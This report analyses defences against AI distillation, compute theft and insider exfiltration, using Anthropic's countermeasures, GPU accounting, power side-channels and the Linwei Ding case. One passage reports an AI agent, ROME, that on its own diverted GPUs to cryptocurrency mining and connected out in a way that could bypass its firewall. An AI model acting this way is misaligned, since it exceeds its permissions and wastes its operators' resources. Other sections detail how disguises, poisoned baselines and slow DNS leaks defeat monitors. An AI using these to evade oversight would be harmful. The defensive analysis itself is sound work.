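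Large campaigns leave little time to act. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic sometimes banned accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. At the average rate Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in July, a campaign could make 72,000 exchanges in two hours. If 70% gave useful examples, it would exceed the budget. A new campaign probably starts more slowly, but the calculation shows why limits have to apply while investigators are still checking links.

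One compromise is to give new accounts small allowances and raise them as evidence of genuine use accumulates. With a limit of 20 requests a day each, 200 new accounts can collect at most 4,000 answers daily. The distiller can respond by opening accounts early and letting them age, or by buying old ones. New customers with large legitimate projects will have to wait or verify their identity.

### Sharing evidence between providers

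A distiller can stay below the limit of 50,000 useful examples at each of several providers. If it collects 40,000 from each of four providers, it has 160,000. The providers would have to compare records to discover the total.

One company's model may be available from several places. The extraction campaigns Anthropic reported used both its own interface and outside cloud platforms. A cloud company may know who paid for an account, while the model's developer knows more about how the model is normally used. Each needs the other's information to make the strongest link between accounts.

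Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It says that in some cases industry partners confirmed its findings because they had seen the same behaviour on their own systems. This is useful outside support, although Anthropic doesn't name the partners or publish what they found.

The agencies want providers to compare activity across models, cloud platforms and resellers. SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established way to do this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have. The White House had already promised in April to share information and help companies coordinate. Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, said it was "underwhelmed" by the proposed actions.

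Companies could compare hashes (scrambled fingerprints) of prompts or payment details instead of exchanging customer records. Ordinary hashes match only exact copies, so changing one word in a prompt would prevent a match. Hashes of payment cards also offer limited privacy, because someone can compute them for every possible card number until one matches. Safer methods use a secret key, which someone has to control.

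Shared evidence can spread mistakes too. If one provider wrongly flags the university course, three others might ban the same students without investigating. Providers should therefore share the reason for a suspicion and when that suspicion expires, not just a list of accounts to block.

### Protecting the most useful part of an answer

A company can also reduce how much a distiller learns from each exchange. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) said new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The methods focus on the reasoning Claude writes before its final answer. Anthropic regards this reasoning as the most valuable data for training another model.

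According to The Tribune and Clubic, Anthropic now restricts the movement of reasoning data between conversations and accounts. It also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract the reasoning, and imposes bans and usage caps on persistent offenders. Since 24 September, it has charged for some blocked requests.

The reported reduction is large, but it is a reduction in reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A distiller might respond by training on more final answers, which would leave the figure unchanged. The figure also depends on Anthropic recognising who is distilling, so a campaign that became harder to recognise could disappear from the count while continuing. Clubic notes that the results come from internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will work against new techniques.

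Even a 99% cut in exchanges can leave enough to matter. Applied to DeepSeek's July exchanges, it would still leave about 8,600 a day, enough to reach 50,000 in six days.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which EconoTimes describes as the share of harmless requests that the classifiers could block. At the 500 million messages a day used in earlier examples, the classifiers could wrongly block up to 500,000 requests a day. Some affected customers may also have to pay for requests that produced no answer. Other developers had to update their software to work with the new restrictions.

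### How much ability the answers transfer

The number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much the rival's model improved. In its January 2025 paper on R1, its reasoning model, DeepSeek described using R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then training smaller models on them. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

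DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with full access to the model's reasoning. The result shows that fewer than a million good examples can transfer much of a narrow skill. A rival might not do as well if the reasoning were hidden, or if it tried to copy every skill. Several campaigns in Anthropic's reports involved more than a million exchanges, so they could plausibly have transferred something valuable.

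Much smaller collections can be useful too. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a larger Qwen model. A limit of 50,000 examples would not have detected this project.

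Reuters says distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has also questioned whether the benefits will last. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him saying that companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. This is hard to reconcile with American agencies' later claim that distillation is central to China's progress, unless the copied abilities are valuable now but likely to fade.

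*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Bahrad Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before imposing new restrictions. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the harvested answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the data to do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish it.

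### Is it theft?

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Z.AI didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as an extension of an older American narrative about stolen intellectual property, and predicts that the US will use that narrative to justify further export controls and sanctions.

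Chinese officials have given a more detailed defence in private. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that US officials raised the issue at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

The disagreement is partly about the law. The Hacker News says it is illegal for competitors to acquire abilities this way, whereas Reuters says distillation is not illegal. Whether a developer may train on a model's answers is a separate legal question from how it got them, so the training may be lawful even if the developer used false identities and broke a contract. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026) that American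 companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law gave them a clear basis to sue.

American developers also face accusations that they took other people's work. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces copyright claims from authors and news publishers. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's material differed from Chinese companies' use of their models, but none had replied by publication.

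Providers can close fraudulently registered accounts for breaking their terms without settling whether the extraction is theft. That question matters more for government action. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft. Sanctioning a company requires strong evidence of who controlled the accounts, and similar prompts alone aren't enough.

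## Balancing the books on computing time

Unlike distillation, theft of computing time leaves a gap in the owner's records. The gap can be hard to find because a company can't exactly measure its computing hours or the work done in them.

### How computing time goes missing

Someone with a stolen cloud password or model-access key can run work at the owner's expense, as strangers tried to do with Symantec's decoy model. The cost appears on the owner's bill, but a small theft is easy to overlook. If an account normally uses $5,000 of computing a day, a thief who uses another $50 a day adds only 1% to the bill.

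An employee, or an intruder with an ordinary login, can hide work on a shared cluster. Suppose a researcher books 512 GPUs for ten hours, finishes in nine and spends the last hour on a private project. The cluster's records show 5,120 approved GPU-hours, including the 512 used for the private project.

An AI agent can divert computing time without anyone asking it to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case from the training of ROME, a model that writes code and uses software tools, by Alibaba-affiliated researchers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred across several runs, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found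 that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was running code.

The agent had diverted GPUs to mining. It had also connected to an outside machine in a way that could bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. No one had prompted it to do either. The researchers don't report how many GPU-hours were lost. Since the agent was mining on GPUs already assigned to its training, checking job records alone would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

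### The balance

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

unaccounted-for compute = GPU-hours available − approved jobs − idle time − faults

The next table gives an invented example for one day on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The errors are standard deviations.

| Entry | GPU-hours | Share of total | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 2,400,000 | 100% | None |
| Approved jobs | 2,040,000 | 85% | 0.5% of the entry, or 10,200 |
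| Idle time | 240,000 | 10% | 5% of the entry, or 12,000 |
| Faults | 96,000 | 4% | 10% of the entry, or 9,600 |
| Unaccounted for | 24,000 | 1% | 18,400 |

If the errors are independent, the error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the others. The missing 24,000 GPU-hours are then only 1.3 standard deviations, a gap that could easily occur on a day without theft.

A balance in hours also misses a thief whose program shares a GPU with an approved one, as the mining agent's did. To detect such a program, the company needs a second balance that compares the number of arithmetic operations the chips performed with the number the approved jobs needed. Operations are much harder to count than hours.

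### Four records of the same hour

| Record | What it measures | Main errors | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Who reserved each GPU, and for how long | Start-up time, crashed jobs that still hold GPUs | List a busy GPU as idle or broken, or a private job as approved |
| Counters on the chip | Utilisation, memory, temperature, power | Limited accuracy, bursts too short to record | Report invented readings or replay old ones |
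| Outside power meter | Electricity drawn | Cooling, power conversion, varying energy per operation | Disguise the work |
| Network monitor | Traffic between machines and to the outside | Encrypted content, jobs that send little | Communicate rarely or imitate approved traffic |

A scheduler log can record reserved time to the second, but not what the program did with it. The entries for idle time and faults are probably the least reliable, because a GPU waiting for repair looks the same in the log as one that somebody has falsely marked as broken.

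The counters on the chip measure actual activity, but not very accurately. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found no published accuracy figure for the energy counter on NVIDIA's A100 chip, so it assumed an error of up to 5%. The operator also controls the software that reads these counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that an operator could forge the readings or replay readings from an approved job.

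A separate power meter can expose such a forgery. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts. If the log and the GPU's own counters show it as idle, but a meter on its power cable reads 300 watts, at least one record is wrong. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made a simple version of this check in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, comparing a desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug.

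The meter has to be close to the chips. An H100, a more recent NVIDIA chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them running while falsely listed as idle would add about 0.6 megawatts. A meter for the whole building could miss that, because it is less than 1% of what 100,000 H100s draw at full load. On a rack of 64 GPUs that should all be idle, the same fraud would raise the GPUs' power from about 5 kilowatts to 45.

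A thief who knows about the rack's power meter could hide more easily inside a busy approved job, where everyone expects high power use. The company would then have to compare the job's network traffic with what it expected, or rerun part of the job. Different teams should control the different records, so that one corrupt administrator can't alter them all to match.

### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

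Nuclear plants have the same accounting problem with uranium and plutonium. Their term for the gap is material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation:

MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

*PB* is the stock at the start of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *PE* is the stock staff measure at the end. In a store of countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Staff at a plant that processes material in bulk, such as powder or liquid, expect some MUF because their measurements are uncertain. They calculate its standard error from the errors in all four terms.

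GPUs resemble the countable items, and the operations they perform resemble the liquid. But computing time has no opening or closing stock, because nobody can save an unused GPU-hour. An inspector who doubts a plutonium figure can often measure the material again, but nobody can remeasure an hour of computing once it has passed, so the company has to record it properly the first time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that, or 80 kg. The theft of a significant quantity would be only a tenth of a standard error. For a 95% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 260 kg would have to be missing.

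Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the IAEA couldn't meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

Inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, in which a thief takes a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which the thief takes small amounts over a long time. The IAEA's goal for protracted diversion is to establish that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over a whole accounting period. It has a separate goal of detecting abrupt diversion in time, which relies on more frequent checks.

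The same distinction applies to the 100,000-GPU cluster. A thief who takes 10,000 GPUs for a weekend uses 480,000 GPU-hours. Each day's loss is 13 standard deviations of the daily balance, so it shows up immediately. If the thief spreads the same theft over a year, it takes about 1,300 GPU-hours a day, or 0.07 standard deviations. Adding up the daily balances, for example with CUSUM, helps only if the errors average out. Even if the errors are independent, the full 480,000 GPU-hours would be only 1.4 standard deviations of the annual total.

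The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks partly on how quickly a thief could use the material. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into a weapon component takes 7 to 10 days, but one to three months if the plutonium is still in used reactor fuel. A company could set the frequency of its computing-time checks in the same way. A thief can use stolen time immediately to answer questions with a model, while training a dangerous model on 1% of a cluster takes months.

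### One per cent of a large cluster

Suppose a thief uses 1% of 100,000 H100-class chips for a year. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that:

1,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The thief could perform that many operations in about 19 months, though GPT-4 is far behind today's best models.

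The illustrative loss budget given earlier was 1% of a training run of concern. For a run the size of GPT-4's, that is 2 × 10^23 operations. The 1,000 chips would use up this budget in six days, and 16 chips would use it up in a year.

Whether the company can distinguish the missing 1% from measurement error depends on whether the errors average out. In the example, one day's error is 0.77% of the total. If the errors are independent from day to day, the error in the daily average falls to about 0.3% after a week, so the missing 1% is about three standard deviations. After a year, it would be about 25 standard deviations.

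As with a wrong traffic baseline, more data doesn't help if the same error recurs every day. For example, the scheduler might always count the minutes a job spends shutting down as idle time. The theft would then stay at 1.3 standard deviations, and the company would have to reduce the recurring error to about 0.33% for it to reach three. Real errors are probably a mixture of those that recur and those that vary from day to day.

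The company can avoid much of the problem by refusing to start any program without a ticket from the scheduler. Every hour of computing time should then have a named owner, and staff can investigate each hour that lacks one instead of looking for a statistical excess. This makes the accounting much more exact, but a thief can still use an approved ticket to run other work.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

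A power meter is a poor way to count operations because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers they chose to use a lot of energy. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

A dishonest operator can run the declared job on cheap numbers, claim that it used expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most this can hide is:

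hidden operations ≤ ((*r*_high − *r*_low) × *D* + Δ*E*) / *r*_hidden

*D* is the number of declared operations, and *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy each could use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the energy the machine uses for everything else, and *r*_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation needs. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared job leaves free.

The next table gives the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity for declared work. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

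| What the inspector knows | Hidden work the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared job ran in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared job uses when the inspector runs it again | 0.34 |
| That hidden work resembles one of two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip was warm throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit work can run at twice the speed of the declared 16-bit work. This figure is a worst case that may not be achievable. But Kimpson and colleagues also built real pairs of runs, one honest and one cheating, that used the same total energy. The best cheating run hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

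The second row applies only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed. Otherwise, rerunning the job leaves the limit at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method can yet give an outside inspector the clock speed. A company checking its own staff is in a better position because it can set the clock speed and decide which jobs run.

Even the lowest limit, 0.059, is too high for detecting the 1% theft. The thief's 1,000 chips run at 40% of their peak speed, so they do only 0.004 of the work the cluster could do at peak, about one-fifteenth of the limit. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from single A100s and nobody has extended the limit to a whole facility.

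### Recognising hidden training

A defender can also check what kind of work a chip is doing. When a model answers a question, data only passes forward through it. During training, the software also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. These steps give training a recognisable, repeating pattern of activity.

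Rahman and Tajdari looked for training by reading nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide, once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and tried 20 kinds of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer chip than the H100, and recorded the current for 17 open models. Each group trained a classifier on examples of training and other work.

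In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe but recorded only approved work and flagged anything that didn't resemble it, so he needed no examples of theft. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a slower meter that measures a whole facility.

| Study | Result without disguise, or overall | Hardest disguise |
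|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, counters on the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, current probe | At least 99.9% of training windows detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility meter | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

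Both classifiers did worst on the disguise that mixed small training updates with ordinary question-answering. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier usually did much better on the other disguises. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when they tested it on a disguise that wasn't in its training data.

Disguising the kind of work also takes computing time, so a thief who does it leaves more hours unaccounted for. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the thief would have to steal 1.4 to 3.3 times as many hours. The disguise that worked best against the simulated facility meter needed 93% to 267% more computing to train a small model equally well.

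On a large cluster, false alarms are a serious problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled 3.06% of readings from other work as training. If 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs were secretly training and the rest were doing other work, it would correctly flag 990 GPUs and wrongly flag about 3,000. Kimpson had one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, the whole cluster would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

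Adding up the evidence for each chip solves much of this. Kimpson found that the check flagged 0.6% of five-second windows when the model was writing text, and nearly all windows during training. A chip used for secret training all day would stand out from the rest by evening. If the thief instead used every chip for 14 minutes a day, the share of flagged windows would rise from 0.6% to about 1.6%. Large training runs need many chips to work at the same time, so the company could also look for windows flagged on many chips at once.

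These estimates assume that results from one chip and one small model hold for the whole cluster. They also assume that the approved work consists of answering questions. On a cluster meant for training, a stolen training run looks much like a legitimate one, so the company has to check each training run against its approved jobs.

The simulated facility meter is also poorly suited to detecting the 1% theft. It is designed to detect one training run that accounts for about 90% of the facility's peak AI power. The simulation included smaller runs of about 1.25% each, but only as innocent background activity.

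An insider can also corrupt the recording of approved work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second windows of approved work, then added 18 windows, or 90 seconds, of training. Detection of one disguised run fell from 100% to zero, with no extra alarms on approved work. The check still recognised undisguised training, so testing it only with that wouldn't have revealed the problem. The company should test it with disguised training as well.

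Computing workloads may become harder to classify as AI systems change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and answering questions may no longer have clearly different signatures. Models also gain more of their ability from long reasoning while they answer, so a thief may not need to train anything.

### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Some governments have tried to make developers report very large training runs. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer could try to avoid such a rule by splitting one run across several cloud providers. Each provider would be paid and its books would balance, but the regulator would not learn the total.

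*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a well-chosen threshold makes it difficult to avoid detection by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers. This works only while the threshold keeps pace with the technology. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could train a model the size of GPT-4 without splitting the run, because it needs only a fifth of that amount.

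A rule can also limit the size of unreported clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer who has to train a large model on groups of at most 16 H100-class chips, with ordinary home internet connecting the groups. At the speeds assumed above, a 16-chip group performs about 2 × 10^23 operations a year. Matching GPT-4's training in a year would take about 100 groups, even if the slow connections wasted no time.

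The groups have to exchange updates, which a network monitor might notice. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could delay the exchanges further to avoid a regular pattern.

Providers therefore need to compare customers as well as traffic. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make each provider responsible for spotting one customer who poses as several, and suggests that providers share information about customers who buy from many of them. Providers could link accounts using the same kinds of evidence they use against distillation, then add up the GPU-hours for each group of linked accounts.

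### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers may object to a provider watching their work. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method is relatively private because it reads power, temperature and utilisation without access to the model's weights or training data. For more detailed checks, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests secure hardware that could let a customer prove specific facts about a job without revealing the code or data.

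Fine-grained power recordings are more sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers can use physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. A probe installed to catch theft could therefore become another way to steal the model, so the company has to guard the recordings and meter them like any other outgoing data. Reports to a regulator also carry a risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that staff who move between the regulator and competing firms could take commercial secrets with them.

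The burden of checking depends on the method. Reading the built-in counters has no measurable effect on a job, according to Rahman and Tajdari, whereas a more detailed profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the job's running time. Outside probes don't affect the job, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator using them would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Rerunning approved jobs uses computing time, and repeating 1% of them on the example cluster would take about 20,000 GPU-hours a day, nearly as much as the thief uses.

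## Catching small removals by insiders and over ordinary network traffic

An employee who copies company documents already has a valid login, and the documents can be too small to show up in the egress ledger. To catch this kind of theft, the company has to count documents instead of bytes and keep a separate count for each person.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material into a notes app on his work laptop and uploaded it as new PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

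The reported number of stolen files grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, and the 2025 version at more than 1,000. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports over 1,200 documents totaling more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team thought he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. After Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, the investigator closed the case.

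Three weeks later Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 587 days old.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge left the theft convictions in place but overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

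On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He must also pay about $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* as $25,000. MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that he is appealing.

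According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them. The case therefore shows how long copying can go unnoticed, but not how much a competitor gained from it.

### What could have exposed it sooner

Google already logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive, according to the Department of Justice. A running total of the files each employee sent to personal storage would probably have exposed Ding in 2022, though this is an inference. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and, according to The Wire China, nearly 600 within about three months. The upload that Google eventually noticed was half the size of the one on the first day.

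How well such a total would have worked depends on how many files innocent employees upload, which Google hasn't published. Ding's lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. If thousands of engineers did the same, a total of 600 files would stand out less.

Searching older logs during the 8 December interview would probably have helped too. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the interview. If the investigator had found the earlier uploads during the interview, Google might have been able to act before Ding made that copy.

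### Totals for each person and each data set

Suppose engineers upload an average of 10 files a month to outside storage, with a standard deviation of 10, and a thief uploads 10 more than that each month. In any one month, the thief is only one standard deviation above average. Over a year, the excess is 120 files, or about 3.5 standard deviations of the annual total if the months vary independently.

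But people differ in ways that don't average out. An engineer who works with outside suppliers might upload 20 files every month for legitimate reasons, and would look exactly like the thief. Comparing each person with colleagues in the same job removes some of this difference. Comparing them with their own past removes more, because the engineer has always uploaded 20 files a month, while the thief used to upload 10.

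Comparing an employee with colleagues works badly if the employee's job is unique, and it misses a whole team that breaks the rules. Comparing employees with their own past behavior misses anyone who has been stealing since they were hired, and it flags honest people who change projects. Ding had worked at Google for three years before the uploads began, so his own past would probably have been a useful baseline.

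The company should also keep a total of the records taken from each valuable data set by all users combined. Suppose a data set has a million training records and the company accepts a loss of 1%, or 10,000. If 20 people each copy 600 records, with no overlap between them, none of them has taken much, but together they have taken 12,000, which is over the limit. The total should count distinct records, so that someone who opens one record 100 times adds only one.

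Keeping a total for each data set requires the company to know which files belong to it. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that the defence at Ding's trial said some of the documents lacked confidentiality notices and nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. The jury still found that the documents were trade secrets, but a total based on labels misses every file that somebody forgot to label. It also misses text that an employee pastes into a new file, unless the company compares the content or counts the documents the employee opened beforehand.

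The company should also track the total each program reads. A backup job that reads the same 200 folders every night is easier to judge than a person, because any new folder is unusual. An AI agent that searches the whole company for its user is harder to judge. The company should add whatever the agent reads to the user's total, or an employee could stay under the limit by having the agent read the files instead.

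### Fifty innocent alerts for one thief

Thieves are rare, so even an accurate alarm mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is a thief. If each innocent employee has a 1% chance of triggering an alert in any month and the thief has an 80% chance, the company gets about 50 false alerts a month, and fewer than 2% of all alerts are correct.

If each alert takes four hours to investigate, alerts about innocent staff take up 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. Over a year, about 11% of innocent staff would trigger at least one alert, assuming the months are independent. An investigator who accepted every plausible excuse would be right about 98% of the time and still miss the thief. This may help explain why Google's investigator closed Ding's case after a conversation and a signed statement.

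A stricter limit would reduce the false alarms, but would also miss more thieves. Adding up the alerts works better. Suppose the company investigates only people with at least three monthly alerts in a year:

| | One alert | Three alerts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent staff flagged in a year | About 570 | About 1 |
| Chance of flagging a thief who triggers an alert in 30% of months | 99% | 75% |

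The second column depends heavily on innocent alerts being independent from month to month. The same few people might trigger them every month because of their jobs, and the rule would then flag all of them. The company can check this by counting how many alerts come from people it has already investigated and cleared. The rule also gives the thief at least three months to take files.

### Joining separate records

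Combining different kinds of evidence can reduce false alarms faster. If 1% of innocent staff trigger an upload alert each month and another 1% trigger a location alert, only about one innocent person in 10,000 should trigger both. Among 5,000 staff, that is about one person every two months. As with linked customer accounts, this estimate is too low if the alerts share a cause. For example, an employee on a business trip may log in from an unusual place and upload files to read on the plane.

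According to the Department of Justice, Google already kept badge scans, login addresses and login confirmations in one database before the thefts, and raised an "Impossible Location Signal" if someone badged into an office while their account was in use elsewhere. In December 2023 another employee scanned Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, to make him appear to be at work. Google discovered this on 29 December by watching footage from the building's entrance.

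A location check can fail if the login appears to come from the same country as the badge scan. In Ding's case, travel records from outside the security team could have helped. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022, and he uploaded files to his first account before and after that trip. Neither fact proves anything alone, but an investigator who compared his yearly upload total with his travel record would have had better questions to ask.

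### Decoy files

A company can also plant decoys, such as files that look valuable but that nobody needs for work, or fake passwords and keys that open nothing. Any attempt to open or use one alerts the company. Decoys are especially useful for protecting secrets so small that metering data transfers would miss their theft.

Decoys have an advantage over most of the tests described so far, because copying slowly doesn't help a thief avoid them. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 50 decoys and a thief copies documents at random. The chance of avoiding every decoy after *n* documents is about 0.995^*n*. The thief has a 48% chance of copying at least one decoy within 129 documents and a 95% chance within 600, whether the copying takes a day or two years.

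Real thieves don't choose files at random. Someone who needs ten specific documents and knows where they are may never access a decoy. An insider may also hear which files are fake.

Innocent people open decoys too. If 5,000 staff each opened 100 documents a month at random from the same collection, they would open decoys 2,500 times a month. The company therefore has to put decoys where ordinary work doesn't lead, and exclude automatic programs such as search indexers and virus scanners. Placing decoys away from ordinary work makes them less likely to catch a thief who stays within their own area of work.

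### Slow leaks through domain-name lookups

A thief who has the files could upload them to a personal storage account, but a more cautious one could use traffic that a company can hardly block, such as requests to the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's address through DNS. If the name it looks up ends in example.com, the request can travel to a server run by the owner of that domain, carrying any data hidden in the first part of the name.

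Researchers have studied this kind of leak for years, and have measured how slow it can be before detection fails.

In *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2019) trained a detector on legitimate DNS lookups and flagged domains whose traffic didn't fit. A second step removed legitimate services that exchange data through lookups. They tested the detector on logs from a working DNS server, with more than 75,000 legitimate uses and almost 2,000 attacks. It caught at least 99% of fast leaks, with a false-positive rate below 0.01%.

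Slow leaks were harder to detect. The method could limit a program trying to avoid detection to about "1kb/h", which Nadler and colleagues compare to ten sets of login details an hour. If "kb" means kilobytes, the program could send 24 KB a day. That would be negligible compared with the size of model weights, but the program could send a 32-byte encryption key in about two minutes.

The method also relied on stored logs, so data could leave before anyone ran the analysis. *Information Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2024) describes a real-time system that keeps a running estimate of how much information has gone to each registered domain, using a fixed amount of memory regardless of traffic. In tests on more than 250 billion real DNS lookups, it detected leaks as slow as 0.7 bytes a second, with a false-positive alert rate below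 0.004.

At 0.7 bytes a second, a thief can send out about 60 KB a day through one domain. Taking the full 36 GB loss budget for weights would require more than 1,600 years at that rate, but documents are much smaller. The government said 2,425 of the pages Ding uploaded contained trade secrets. At an assumed 3 KB of plain text per page, those pages would total about 7 MB, which a thief could send out through a single domain in four months.

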